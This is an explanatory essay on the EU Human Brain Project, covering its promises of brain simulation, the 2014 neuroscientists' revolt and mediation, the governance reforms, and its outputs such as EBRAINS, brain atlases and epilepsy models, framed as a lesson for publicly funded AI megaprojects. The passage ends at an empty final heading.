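# The Human Brain Project as a Cautionary Tale for AI Megaprojects

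## What was the Human Brain Project, and what did it promise?

The Human Brain Project (HBP) was a European Union research programme in neuroscience and computing that ran from October 2013 to September 2023. Its first leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years. The programme ended without one, and left behind EBRAINS, an online platform of brain atlases, data, models and computing services.

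The HBP was one of the first two Future and Emerging Technologies (FET) Flagships, ten-year programmes that the European Commission set up and announced at about €1 billion each. The Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) coordinated the HBP, which had more than a hundred partner institutions. People now cite the project as a warning in arguments about a "CERN for AI", a large, publicly funded, multinational AI laboratory modelled on the European particle physics centre. How good a warning it is depends first on what the project promised to do, which its leaders described differently at different times.

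### From pairs of neurons to a whole brain

Neurons are cells that signal by electrical pulses, or spikes, and a synapse is the contact through which one neuron influences another. Markram made his name studying synapses. In 1994, as a postdoctoral researcher in Heidelberg, he placed microscopic pipettes on two living rat neurons at once and measured the signals between them. Stefan Theil, in Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015), credits him with being the first to do this. The work showed how synapses strengthen and weaken. By 1998 Markram was a professor at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, and he was frustrated that laboratories were publishing tens of thousands of neuroscience studies a year while neither the understanding of the brain nor the treatment of its disorders seemed to advance much. He also had a personal reason, because his son Kai had been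 diagnosed with autism. Markram told The Guardian in 2013 that he hoped to enter a simulation of Kai's brain and see the world from there.

In 2005 Markram founded the Blue Brain Project at EPFL to combine what other researchers had studied in separate parts. The project set out to reconstruct and simulate pieces of rodent brain on an IBM supercomputer, starting with a cortical column, a cylinder of the brain's outer layer about half a millimetre across that holds a few tens of thousands of cells. Markram (2012), writing in Scientific American, recalled sending a simulated electrical pulse into the virtual column in 2008. Spikes travelled between its layers, as they do in slices of living brain, and continued after the pulse had stopped, although nobody had programmed the column to behave this way.

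On 22 July 2009, Markram presented the idea at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford. "We can do it within 10 years," he told the audience, adding that if his team succeeded, it would send a hologram to talk to them. *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), an article in The Atlantic, held him to that prediction on its tenth anniversary. Markram later said that he had never meant the simulation to do much by itself and had wanted a test bed on which scientists could try out hypotheses, which is hard to reconcile with his promise of a talking hologram.

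Markram proposed to simulate a generic human brain, assembled from general rules about how brains grow and connect. His plan differed from whole brain emulation, which copies one particular brain in software closely enough that the copy behaves as the original would, although the remark about his son comes close to describing emulation.

### What the consortium put in writing

The TED talk was one man's promise, made before the Human Brain Project existed. The project's consortium set a softer main goal in its first flagship proposal, submitted in October 2010, which was to "pave the way" to simulating the complete human brain. But in the same document the consortium also undertook to "completely solve the technological challenges" of simulating a human brain down to its molecules, and it looked forward to robots intelligent enough to work as domestic helpers, carers and butlers.

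Markram's own article came out in June 2012, eight months before the Commission was due to name the winners. He wrote that scientists could be running the first simulations of a human brain by the end of the decade, and his article included a chart that put a complete rodent brain at 2014 and a complete human brain at 2023. But he conceded that a molecular simulation of the whole human brain would stay out of reach even on an exascale computer, which performs a quintillion operations a second.

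The winning proposal followed in October 2012. Its stated aim was to "lay the technical foundations for a new model of ICT-based brain research" (ICT is information and communication technology). The project would start a community effort that would lead to a new understanding of the brain, new treatments and brain-like computers. The statement of aims does not mention a simulated brain or give a date. The project's own summary, Human Brain Project (2013), adds that outside researchers would be able to use its computing platforms within thirty months and would receive a growing share of the budget. CORDIS, the EU's database of research grants, lists similarly practical goals for the first phase, namely first versions of six platforms for brain data, brain simulation, supercomputing, medical data, brain-like chips and robots. The grander ambition appears there only in the phrase "ultimately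 to emulate" the brain's computational capabilities.

Later verdicts on the HBP depend on which of these texts it is judged against. The project's final report, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* (2023), quotes the October 2012 aim and declares that the HBP has delivered. The Atlantic article quotes the TED talk and declares that Markram failed. Each is right about the text it quotes. The 2012 proposal is the fairer measure of what the consortium owed the Commission, because it is what the Commission agreed to fund. Markram first made the ten-year promise before the project began, but it still counts because he renewed it in print, with a date, in an article that named the HBP and appeared while the competition was running.

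### How bottom-up simulation works

Markram's method was bottom-up simulation, which meant building detailed models of single cells and their connections, joining them, and hoping that brain function would appear in the whole. Cognitive and systems neuroscientists instead start with perception, memory, decisions or behaviour and ask which circuits and regions produce them.

The fullest example of the method is a block of rat cortex that Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, rebuilt in software. The block has a volume of 0.29 cubic millimetres and comes from the area that receives touch from the hind leg in two-week-old rats. The procedure went roughly like this:

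1. Sample and classify the cells. The team recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat cortex. Only 2,052 of them took the stain well enough for experts to sort them by shape, and 1,009 became three-dimensional digital models. This gave 55 shape types. Software then regrew branches that the slicing had cut off, and made clones with slightly altered branches to add variety.
2. Fit electrical models. The researchers applied standard currents to more than 3,900 neurons and sorted the firing patterns into 11 electrical types. Shape and firing pattern together gave 207 kinds of neuron, and the team built models that reproduced the firing of each electrical type.
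3. Place the cells in a volume. Published cell densities ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, too few to account for the synapses, so the team counted again and got about 109,000. A program then filled a six-sided prism, two millimetres tall, with about 31,000 neurons at random positions in the correct layers.
4. Infer the connections. Nobody had mapped the wiring of such a block. The software found every point where one cell's output branch came close enough to another's input branch to touch it, some 640 million points in all, and discarded most of them by rules that matched the known number and spacing of synapses. About 37 million synapses survived, in 8 million connections. That is one candidate in seventeen.
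5. Run the model. In one experiment the team sent a pulse down 60 simulated fibres from the thalamus, the relay through which touch signals reach the cortex, to imitate the flick of a single whisker.
6. Compare the result with recordings. Most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, generally led by the inhibitory cells, which damp their neighbours. Another laboratory had found the same in living rats. Fewer of the model's cells reduced their firing than in the animals.

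Markram explained in 2012 that when the model and a recording disagree, the researchers check the data and refine the rules. But the 2015 team followed a policy it called "zero tweak" and left every parameter unchanged when it compared the model with living animals.

This was a real test, because the team had inferred most of the wiring and the simulated activity still resembled that of real cortex in several respects that nobody had built in. The test was also limited, because the team chose experiments that it could feasibly imitate and compared a model of the hind-leg area in young rats with the whisker area of adult rats. The resemblance was in the timing and pattern of spikes. The simulated block did not perceive or remember anything, and critics dismissed it as a great deal of work that revealed nothing new.

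The paper appeared in October 2015, two years after the HBP had started. Until then, as Theil pointed out in Scientific American, Markram had published no comprehensive account of Blue Brain's findings in a peer-reviewed journal. The Commission had therefore backed a scaled-up version of the method before outside scientists could properly examine the smaller one.

### From 31,000 neurons to 86 billion

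A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Set against the 2015 block:

- neurons: 86 billion ÷ 31,000 ≈ 2.8 million times as many
- synapses: 100 trillion ÷ 37 million ≈ 2.7 million times as many

The team was still far from reconstructing even a rat brain. The block contained about 0.016 per cent of a rat's neurons, based on Markram's figure of 200 million for the whole brain. (The Atlantic's figure of 0.15 per cent is about ten times too high.) The 2012 chart projected a complete rodent brain for 2014, but the reconstruction the team published in 2015 was still on the scale of the single column that the chart dated to 2008.

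Multiplication also makes the task look easier than it was, because 2.8 million copies of the block would only make a large amount of rat hind-leg cortex. A human brain has many other regions, and each would need its own census of cell types, densities and firing patterns, taken from human tissue. The rat census had used slices of fresh brain from a great many animals, and ethical limits rule out most such experiments on people, as Markram acknowledged. He also agreed with his critics that nobody could measure all the brain's connections. To get around both problems, he planned to find the rules by which brains wire themselves, use them to build a rodent brain, and gradually add human detail to that template.

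That left the long-range wiring between regions, which a block of one region can hardly supply and which was still a gap after the HBP ended. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2024) describes a simulation with 3.5 million simplified neurons, in which a small patch represents each area of one hemisphere. Its builders had to use data from other species to decide in which layers the connections between areas begin and end. They also had to strengthen those connections before the model reproduced some aspects of recordings from humans.

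Computing power was the more predictable obstacle. Markram estimated that simulating a human brain at the level of cells would require an exascale computer, and he expected such machines around 2020. Europe's first two were due in 2024 and 2025, after the project had closed.

### The flagship competition

A part of the Commission that deals with digital technology funded the project, largely for industrial reasons. Theil reports that in 2009 officials there feared Europe was falling further behind the United States in computing and digital services, and began to set up a contest for very large projects that would let Europe "take the lead" in emerging technologies. A brain simulated on a supercomputer, with spin-offs in medicine, robotics and chips, suited that purpose well. Yet when Modic and Feldman compared the HBP with its American counterpart in *Mapping the human brain* (2017), they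 found only three companies among the HBP's listed partners.

Modic and Feldman also note that in 2009 Markram belonged to the Commission's advisory group on information technology, which published two reports that year on future technologies and possible flagships. One listed recording and imaging the brain as a long-term challenge, and the other included "Simulating Life" and "Neuro-ICT" among possible directions. Markram later won the contest that followed this advice, though Modic and Feldman do not say that he steered the outcome.

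Six projects reached the final. Besides the HBP, FLAG-ERA's *FLAG ERA JTC 2017 HBP* (2017) lists graphene research, companion robots, a medical data project and Guardian Angels for a Smarter Planet among the finalists. A jury of 25 experts picked two winners, the HBP and the Graphene Flagship, and the Commission announced them in January 2013. According to Scientific American, the jury included at least one neuroscientist, and the other members came from other fields. The Commission never released their names, so outsiders could not check who had judged the neuroscience. It said that secrecy protected the experts from repercussions and the procedure from interference, and maintained that scientific excellence had decided the result.

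The Commission was to pay about €500 million over ten years, and national, public and private funders were to provide about as much again, mostly through partnering projects, which were research attached to the HBP but funded by others. Press reports often say, wrongly, that the EU awarded Markram the full €1 billion. The first grant was about €54 million for a thirty-month "ramp-up" phase, or some €22 million a year, compared with an average of €100 million a year if the reports had been right. The HBP moved to the flagship scheme's own funding only in October 2015, when the parties signed a framework agreement.

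The half of the money that had to come from outside was even less certain. Modic and Feldman found that funding bodies from only eleven countries joined the 2015 call for partnering projects, and Germany's were not among them. Frégnac and Laurent had already warned in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (2014) that neuroscientists who had signed an open letter against the HBP that July were pledging to stay out of the partnering projects, which had to raise half the money. Even the full €1 billion might not have paid for a simulated brain. Markram himself had written in 2012 that the final cost would probably match or exceed that of the Human Genome Project, which came to roughly $3 billion in 1991 dollars.

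Christoph Ebell, who became the HBP's executive director during its later reorganisation, blamed the competition for much of the exaggeration. He told Theil that politicians wanted to help European industry catch up, and that Markram "told them exactly what they wanted to hear". Someone in a meeting would ask for a more exciting text, the applicants would promise more, and soon everyone, including the scientists, was repeating the promises. Ebell called this a feedback loop and said it was very effective with so much money at stake.

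Ebell had inherited other people's problems and had reason to blame Brussels and his predecessors. His account also explains less than it seems to, because the competition did not produce the ten-year promise. Markram made it in his TED talk the year before the call for proposals, and the consortium's formal goal became more modest between 2010 and 2012. But the competition did reward Markram, and it gave the applicants little reason to correct him in public. The jury was better placed to object, but it may have had only one member who knew the field.

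## Why did neuroscientists revolt, and what did the mediators find?

Many neuroscientists who knew the field had stayed out of the HBP from the start because they thought its approach was too narrow. Others joined despite their doubts. Frégnac and Laurent admitted that they had signed up without believing every promise used to sell the project. They thought such an opportunity was unlikely to come again and trusted the participants to work out the details together. In September 2014, less than a year after the launch, the two wrote that neuroscientists who had supported the HBP felt taken advantage of.

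### The cut and the open letter

The HBP began preparing its second phase in January 2014, three months into its first. The executive committee in charge consisted of Markram, the neurologist Richard Frackowiak and the physicist Karlheinz Meier, who headed the computing work. According to Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan*, a news report from that July, months of quarrelling reached a crisis at the end of May, when the committee decided to cut several parts of the project from the second phase, including the subproject on cognitive neuroscience.

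Stanislas Dehaene, who led that subproject and had just won the Brain Prize, withdrew on 30 May. He complained of bureaucracy and "gobbledegook", and saw no need to rewrite the project only months after it began. The HBP lost eighteen laboratories along with the subproject. Frégnac and Laurent say their leaders resigned over the plan, while the project's other critics wrote that the HBP had deleted them. The committee also ended research on non-human primates and confined the experimental work mainly to human brain imaging and atlases. Such atlases catalogue features like cell types and gene expression across the brain, without experiments to find out what the parts do.

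The HBP submitted the plan to the European Commission in June. On 7 July, 154 scientists protested in the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). Zachary Mainen of the Champalimaud Centre in Lisbon and Alexandre Pouget of the University of Geneva organised it, and the signatories included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that autumn. The signatories wrote that the HBP was "not on course" and that the Commission should scrutinise its science and management before renewing it.

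A formal review was already due. The signatories wanted independent reviewers whose names the Commission would publish, and they wanted some of them to join the project's external steering committee afterwards to make sure the HBP acted on their advice. If the Commission could not arrange this, they asked it to redirect the money to neuroscience more broadly. They favoured grants for individual investigators with their own research ideas, awarded through the European Research Council, the EU's funder of basic research. If the Commission did neither, they pledged not to apply for partnering projects and to urge their colleagues not to apply either.

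Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) reported more than 500 names on the list by 10 July. Two weeks later, Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014) reported over 700, including students. The list eventually passed 800.

Markram told Nature that the critics were a minority of the HBP's participants. He may have been right, since some of the signatories had no connection with the project. But a boycott by outsiders still threatened the HBP, because partnering projects were to supply half of the second phase's budget, about €50 million a year, and no government had promised that money. It would arrive only if scientists outside the core project won grants from their own national or regional agencies and the HBP's managers then accepted their work. Frégnac and Laurent called this half of the budget "entirely hypothetical". They warned that a boycott could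 also leave the HBP's planned databases empty, because scientists who stayed away would keep their data.

### Would the simulation have explained anything?

Most critics thought it was too early to simulate a human brain. Peter Dayan, who directed computational neuroscience at University College London and had signed the letter, called the plan "radically premature" in The Guardian (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020). Frégnac and Laurent argued that nobody had a detailed map of the connections within and between brain areas, or a common format for data that laboratories had collected under different conditions. Most importantly, in their view, nobody had formulated biological hypotheses for the simulations to test.

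The lack of hypotheses matters because a modeller has to decide what to leave out. Tim Requarth wrote in Nautilus in April 2015 that a researcher studying a drug that acts on the brain's chemical messengers may have to simulate molecules, while one studying how networks of neurons produce thought can model whole cells or something coarser. He also gave the example of weather forecasters, who do not simulate every atom in the atmosphere because fluid mechanics and thermodynamics let them work with pressure and temperature. Neuroscientists had no comparable theory to show which details of the brain they could ignore.

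Christof Koch of the Allen Institute for Brain Science gave Requarth the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists had mapped the connections between its 302 neurons by 1986, but nearly thirty years later, Koch said, nobody had a complete model of the animal. So the kind of wiring map that Frégnac and Laurent wanted for the human brain had not been enough to produce a complete model of even a worm.

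Some critics went further and argued that a detailed simulation would not explain cognition even if it ran. Theil, in Scientific American, reported a comparison to copying a computer's hardware atom by atom, which would reveal little about the software. Eve Marder of Brandeis University told Requarth that the builders would have to guess many of the details and end up with something "as complex as the biological system, but wrong".

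This argument is less secure. Markram said he wanted a simulation that could serve as a test bed. In a faithful one, researchers could record from every cell and switch off any connection, which they cannot do in a living person. But to know that the simulation was faithful, they would first need measurements of what real circuits do when an animal or a person perceives, remembers or decides. Cognitive and systems neuroscientists make these measurements. The committee had therefore cut the researchers best placed to check the simulation, which weakened Markram's plan even on his own view of how brain research should work.

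The critics also complained that the HBP had become a computing project. Frégnac and Laurent described it as "an expensive database-management project", and Mainen said that it had no realistic plan for understanding brain function, contrary to how its leaders had sold it. They objected that this computing work was treated as Europe's main investment in neuroscience and might draw money away from basic research. Frégnac and Laurent would accept a purely technological project under a new name. They also suggested separating the computing from the neuroscience, or restoring experimental work to the HBP, which they thought would be hardest.

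### Who controlled the money

The cut caused more anger because only three people had made it. Frégnac and Laurent pointed out that researchers with grants of a few tens of thousands of euros face strict oversight, yet the Commission had left nearly all of the HBP's design, management and decisions to one university and three scientists, two of them on that university's faculty. They were also concerned that some partners had not seen the 180-page draft of the next partnership agreement. Few partners seemed to know of a plan for a private, Swiss-run foundation that would exploit the project's commercial opportunities.

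### How the HBP answered

New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter* reproduced the project's official reply, which was conciliatory. The project's members said they were "saddened" by the letter and invited the signatories to discuss their concerns with the HBP's scientists. Markram was less conciliatory. "Every new paradigm comes with this kind of difficulty," he said in the BBC's *Neuroscientists attack 'off-course' human brain project*, and he told Nature that complaints about transparency were "entirely groundless". Meier, who sat on the committee he was defending, said that his computing section was happy and that biologists were perhaps less used than physicists to projects of this size.

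Markram accepted some changes that the HBP's own advisory boards had proposed. Subproject leaders would elect the chair, who could not be one of them, and would elect the executive committee for terms of at most three years. Mainen replied that the project should represent the views of all its members and of neuroscientists at large, and that better elections for the executive would not achieve this.

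The HBP's defenders compared it with the Human Genome Project, which many biologists had also attacked at first and which went on to succeed. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had well-defined goals and mostly technological problems. Their argument is stronger because good and bad projects alike can meet early hostility, and the genome researchers knew what a finished result would look like.

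The HBP's leaders also said that people had misunderstood them. They now described the simulation as a tool for organising the world's brain data, and said the HBP had always been a technology project as well as a neuroscience one. The modest aim of the 2012 proposal partly supports them, but Requarth found their explanation hard to reconcile with the publicity about a simulated brain.

Years later, in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Markram said that some scientists had been "not ready to be united". If he meant that neuroscientists lacked a theory to unite behind, his critics had given that in 2014 as a reason not to put so much money into a single plan.

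### The mediation

The Commission at first supported the project. Robert Madelin, the official in charge of its digital agenda, responded in July 2014 that he was confident the review already under way would deal with the complaints. The Commission defended the HBP's right to set its own research scope but said it would examine the project's management.

In September Philippe Gillet of EPFL became president of the HBP's board of directors. The following month the board decided to start a mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research centre in Germany. This sequence comes from slides that the project prepared for its funders (Human Brain Project, 2015), but other accounts differ. Research Professional News reports that the Commission requested the mediation. Theil writes that Markram started it in March 2015, which cannot be right, because the mediators published their report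 that month. The HBP board most likely started it. Mainen, who had no reason to flatter the project, also said that the HBP had organised the mediation.

Marquardt's 27-member committee included people with ties to both sides of the dispute. Dayan had signed the open letter, and Marquardt's own research centre ran one of the HBP's supercomputers. Still, Theil reports that all but two of the members agreed with the critics on almost every point.

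Their 53-page report came out on 19 March 2015. PsyPost's *After years of conflict, huge project could help scientists decipher the brain* quotes the mediators as calling the HBP "visionary" but "overly ambitious" in its plan to simulate the whole human brain. They judged that the simulation still made up "much of the core of the HBP", despite what the project's leaders now said. They also judged that the project had damaged its scientific credibility by raising "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases.

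The mediators were harsher about the management, which critics had called autocratic. Scientific American's *Human Brain Project Needs a Rethink* (2015), a reprint of a Nature editorial, contains the longest extracts from their report. They found that Markram chaired every decision-making, executive and management body in the HBP, supervised the administrators who served those bodies, appointed the management team, and sat on all the boards that were supposed to advise him. They also documented a conflict of interest. According to Theil, they found that Markram and two other scientists controlled the board of directors, and so the distribution of money among 112 institutions, and that the board's decisions benefited their own projects and those of several other board members.

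On the science, the mediators recommended that the HBP focus on software and hardware for handling brain data, and break the simulation into smaller, better-defined computing problems. They wanted cognitive and systems neuroscientists to return and help build these tools and test them on concrete questions, such as how an animal finds its way or makes decisions in pursuit of a goal. They also wanted to restore research on non-human primates, because most of the available data came from mice, whose brains are very different from human brains.

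According to Research Professional News, the mediators also identified three pressures on the project's finances: reduced EU funding, widening scientific goals, and the reluctance of national agencies to become partners. Their advice to restore cognitive neuroscience and primate research would widen the project again, but it might also make the agencies less reluctant if it ended the boycott.

Most of the board of directors told the mediators that the scientific advice would turn a "visionary project into an average one" and that brain simulation was the HBP's "unique selling point". They were right about the publicity, since without the simulation the HBP was a large programme of databases, software and computing. But the mediators thought those were the parts worth keeping. Dayan called the simulation "scientifically misguided" but agreed with Markram that neuroscientists badly needed a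 way to find out what their colleagues already knew.

### The Commission's own review

Days before the mediators published, the Commission released its own reviewers' findings. Grant, in *Human Brain Project Reviewed*, summarised them as an order to reform or die, with a deadline in June. The HBP told its funders that the review was "positive" and that the reviewers had ranked it as a good project that had met many of its first-year goals. Both descriptions can be accurate if the reviewers were satisfied with the early work but not with how the project's leaders ran it. Theil found the review much less explicit than the mediators' report about the governance problems, although it required changes.

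Only the Commission and the HBP knew who the reviewers were, although the signatories had asked eight months earlier for them to be named publicly. The mediators' conclusions were easier to trust, partly because committee members such as Dayan and the Munich neuroscientist Andreas Herz defended them in public.

### The restructuring

The board had already voted on 26 February 2015 to disband the executive committee, and the board's 22 members took over the committee's powers, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). Gènéthique's *Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that in mid-March the board accepted the mediators' recommendations, despite its members' objections, and voted to bring cognitive neuroscience back. It had little choice, since few EU member states had committed any of the money expected from them.

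The HBP restored cognitive neuroscience through an open competition. Its call for projects in systems and cognitive neuroscience ran from 15 May to 3 July, and it chose four projects, worth €8 million in all. The HBP described this as a tenth of its core budget. It was about 9 per cent of the €89 million that the Commission was to grant for the next two-year phase. This was a real concession, but the money was still a small part of a project that its leaders had presented as a way to understand the brain.

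A working group that included directors from CERN and the European Space Agency designed a new governance structure. Frégnac and Laurent had named both organisations as the kind that normally run projects of this size. Amunts, Ebell and colleagues describe the main parts of the structure in *The Human Brain Project*: a Stakeholder Board with the highest authority, a Directorate to run the project, and a Science and Infrastructure Board to lead the research. The plan also included a separate legal entity for the HBP, an audit committee and outside boards for scientific and ethical advice. One person could no longer chair, manage and advise the project at once. Ebell told Theil that every group, including Markram's, would also have to reapply for funding every two years.

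Markram lost his executive position. By autumn 2015 he was sending a representative to internal meetings instead of attending, and the new management had ordered him not to talk to the press.

The critics were not yet satisfied. In Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* (2015), published that September, Mainen said things had gone in the right direction "but may not go far enough". He could see the new board but could not tell whether the HBP would follow the scientific advice. For the same reason, Dayan was waiting for the new framework agreement, which the parties signed the following month. Ebell (2016) called the challenges of 2014 and early 2015 "existential" and presented the HBP as a "self-improving system", although it had reformed only after hundreds of outsiders threatened to boycott it.

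### Was the Commission more to blame than Markram?

Most accounts of the crisis focus on Markram, but Theil argued in Scientific American that the deeper fault lay with the EU, and two of the mediators agreed. Herz said that the "real problem" was how the EU made decisions. Dayan could not remember a project of this size being so badly run, and called the affair "a shocking reflection" on the EU's decision-making.

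A good deal of evidence supports them. Only the Commission could set conditions before it paid, and in 2013 it did not insist on the usual checks. Thomas Skordas, who headed its flagship programme, told Nature that the Commission monitored its projects closely and could intervene when necessary, so it could not claim to have been powerless. Yet it began to speak of governance problems only after the open letter.

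The organisers of the Graphene Flagship, the other winner of the same competition, put all the subproject leaders on its executive board, and the project attracted little controversy. The Commission's rules therefore allowed a better structure than the one the HBP's leaders chose. The comparison is imperfect, because the graphene researchers were finding uses for a known material and had less to disagree about. Alison Abbott, who reviewed a documentary about the affair for Nature, blamed Markram's leadership style and "irresolvable differences in scientific opinion", which a different management structure would not have settled.

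On balance the Commission was more at fault for the governance, because it could have prevented the conflicts of interest with ordinary grant conditions. But Markram, Frackowiak and Meier made the decision that set off the revolt, and nobody has produced evidence that the Commission told them to drop cognitive neuroscience. Destexhe (2021), a founding member, objected in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* to the idea that the HBP was purely Markram's creation. If Destexhe is right, the other founders share the responsibility for how it began, as do the neuroscientists who joined without believing its promises and protested together only when the committee cut their colleagues' work.

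## What did the project deliver, and did it fail?

The HBP ran for another eight years after the restructuring, and most of its useful results date from that time. It also spent far less than the billion euros reported in headlines.

### What it cost

A Nature article reprinted by Scientific American in August 2023 put the HBP's total funding at €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million. But the Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole €607 million as EU funding.

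Nature's figures are almost certainly right. The EBRAINS website gives €607 million as the total "including partner contributions", and the individual grants also support them. The Commission paid about €54 million for the ramp-up phase, €89 million for 2016 to 2018 and, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *The Human Brain Project has entered its third phase* (2018), €88 million for 2018 to 2020. It also put €25 million into a linked supercomputing project. An EU total of €406 million would leave €150 million for the last three and a half years, or €43 million a year, close to the earlier rate. An EU total of €607 million would mean the Commission more than doubled its annual spending, to €100 million, in that final period.

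The EU paid about four-fifths of the €500 million expected of it. Frégnac and Laurent had called the partners' share hypothetical, and the partners contributed two-fifths of it, some €201 million.

### From a simulated brain to a platform

The HBP kept its official goal after the restructuring, and the CORDIS entry for the 2016–2018 grant still includes the old phrase about emulating the brain. The daily work changed more. In 2016 the HBP opened its six platforms, which Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific research director, later told Scientific American were "rather independent" at first. To connect them, the HBP set up "co-design" projects, in which neuroscientists and engineers decided together what a tool had to do before anyone built it.

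The top management changed several times between 2016 and 2020. EPFL, the university at the centre of the 2014 complaints, was still the coordinator when the 2016 grant began, but a separate association, EBRAINS, took over in 2021. By then the EBRAINS platform had become the main product. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the final report to the Commission, lists establishing EBRAINS first among the objectives for the last phase. The objectives also include more capacity for modelling brain networks, but not a simulation of a complete human brain.

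### Maps of the brain

The HBP's best-known scientific result is the Multilevel Human Brain Atlas. Researchers cut donated brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained them to show the cell bodies, and drew borders between brain areas where the arrangement of cells changes. Because no two brains are alike, they compared several and mapped how likely each point is to belong to each area. The atlas now has more than 200 such maps, linked to data on nerve fibres, chemical receptors and gene activity.

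Researchers used the atlas to identify six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex. Another group compared brain scans of 73 people with depression and 73 healthy people, using maps that divide the frontal pole, the foremost part of the brain, into two areas. The groups differed most in the inner area on the left side. The researchers could not have located the loss of tissue so precisely with ordinary anatomical landmarks. However, the HBP did not create the atlas's most detailed component, BigBrain, a reconstruction of one person's brain at nearly cellular resolution. Amunts and her colleagues published it in 2013, before the project had done any work of its own.

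A model of CA1, a part of the hippocampus that is important for memory, comes closer to what Markram had in mind. HBP researchers wrote algorithms that turn microscope images into a full-scale scaffold of a brain region, which specifies only where the cells lie and how they connect. Their CA1 scaffold has about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses, about 160 times as many neurons and a thousand times as many synapses as the 2015 block of rat cortex. But a human brain has about 17,000 times as many neurons as this scaffold. Researchers also still have to simulate the scaffold's activity and compare the results with recordings.

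### Brain-inspired computers

A conventional supercomputer needs several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large, detailed network of neurons. Learning and development take hours or years, so researchers can hardly study them this way. The HBP supported two neuromorphic computers, whose hardware works somewhat like such a network.

SpiNNaker has a very large number of simple digital processors that send each other spikes as short messages. It updates its neurons every millisecond, so it runs at the speed of a living brain, which makes it suitable for robots. BrainScaleS uses analog circuits that behave electrically like neurons, with 448 chips on each silicon wafer. It runs about ten thousand times faster than biology, so it can simulate a day of learning in under nine seconds.

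Both machines came out of earlier projects. The HBP mainly paid for the software that let outside researchers use them, and it supported a second generation of each. Several HBP groups also competed to run the same model of a small piece of cortex in real time. Pipa and colleagues report that SpiNNaker did this first, on old hardware, and that the groups using graphics processors and supercomputers matched it later with much newer chips. SpiNNcloud Systems, a spin-off from Dresden, sells the second version of SpiNNaker and has pilot projects with BMW and Infineon. The project's larger original goal was to build machines that learn like a brain and remove a major obstacle to progress in computing, but during the HBP's decade most AI developers chose graphics processors instead.

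### Virtual brains for epilepsy surgery

Drugs fail to control seizures in about three in ten people with epilepsy. Some of these patients can have surgery to remove or destroy the tissue where the seizures begin. Surgeons often miss part of that tissue because they can place electrodes in only a few parts of the brain. Viktor Jirsa of Aix-Marseille University, who leads the HBP's work on this problem, told MedicalExpo's *Neuroscience* that 30 to 65 per cent of operations succeed.

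His group's answer is the Virtual Epileptic Patient, a computer model of one person's brain. The review *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* describes the procedure. The modellers use an MRI scan to divide the patient's brain into regions, and a second kind of scan to estimate how strongly fibres connect them. They give each region a small set of equations that can switch between normal activity and a seizure. They then use statistical inference to find the settings under which the model best reproduces the seizures recorded by the patient's electrodes. The regions that these settings make most prone to seizures are the likely source, and the team can try out an operation on the model before surgery.

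In a retrospective test on 53 patients, the model had a precision of 0.6, meaning that doctors had also marked about six in ten of the regions it marked. This figure is hard to interpret because, if doctors often misjudge where seizures start, a model that always agreed with them would be no improvement.

The EPINOV trial, which began in June 2019, is a better test. Its 356 patients were randomly assigned to two groups, according to the registry data in Veeva's *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using Virtual Epileptic Patient software VEP*. Surgeons see the model's estimate for one group and plan as usual for the other. The trial is open label, so doctors and patients know who is in which group, which could influence how they treat and report seizures. EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, an account of a session at the platform's 2025 summit, reports that the evaluation phase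 was due to end by late 2026, with the analysis to follow. The speakers presented two cases. In one, the model suggested that a smaller operation could have stopped the seizures.

Nobody yet knows whether the models make surgery more successful. CORDIS already lists surgery guided by brain simulation among the project's practical applications. The trial does use simulation this way, but the listing is little evidence that it helps patients. Even if the trial succeeds, hospitals would not get the software at once, because VB-Tech, the company developing it, would have to test its commercial version separately.

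Whatever the trial finds, the model differs from Markram's method because it represents brain regions rather than individual cells and is fitted top-down to the patient's seizures. Pipa and colleagues call personalised modelling an "unforeseen" advance. The HBP's most promising medical result therefore came from simulation, as its founders had hoped, but of a much coarser kind than they had advertised.

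### Who uses EBRAINS?

EBRAINS provides the atlases, more than a thousand datasets, about 160 software tools and access to supercomputers in five countries. It had 8,475 users from about 1,500 institutions by September 2023, and more than 10,000 users the following year. Its search engine for data and models handled about 70,000 searches a month in 2024, and the human atlas had about 1,500 users a month.

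These numbers are respectable for specialised scientific software, but Pipa and colleagues warn that the user count may be biased because it does not separate people who logged in once from regular users. They also lacked an exact count of users outside the consortium, which is needed to judge whether the HBP had built something for neuroscience at large or mainly for itself. Installation counts can also mislead. CORDIS reports that the Medical Informatics Platform, which analyses patient data without moving it out of the hospital, is installed in 60 hospitals across Europe, but Pipa and colleagues found that its use "has remained limited".

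EBRAINS's funding is less secure than a permanent facility needs. In March 2023 the Commission turned down an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, then reopened the call in June after talks with the HBP. The money arrived in January 2024 and was to last until 2026. EBRAINS also has national nodes in eleven countries and a place on the European roadmap for research infrastructures, which makes it easier to ask governments for money but does not provide any. Pipa and colleagues expect it to need further public support to grow.

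### The Commission's verdict

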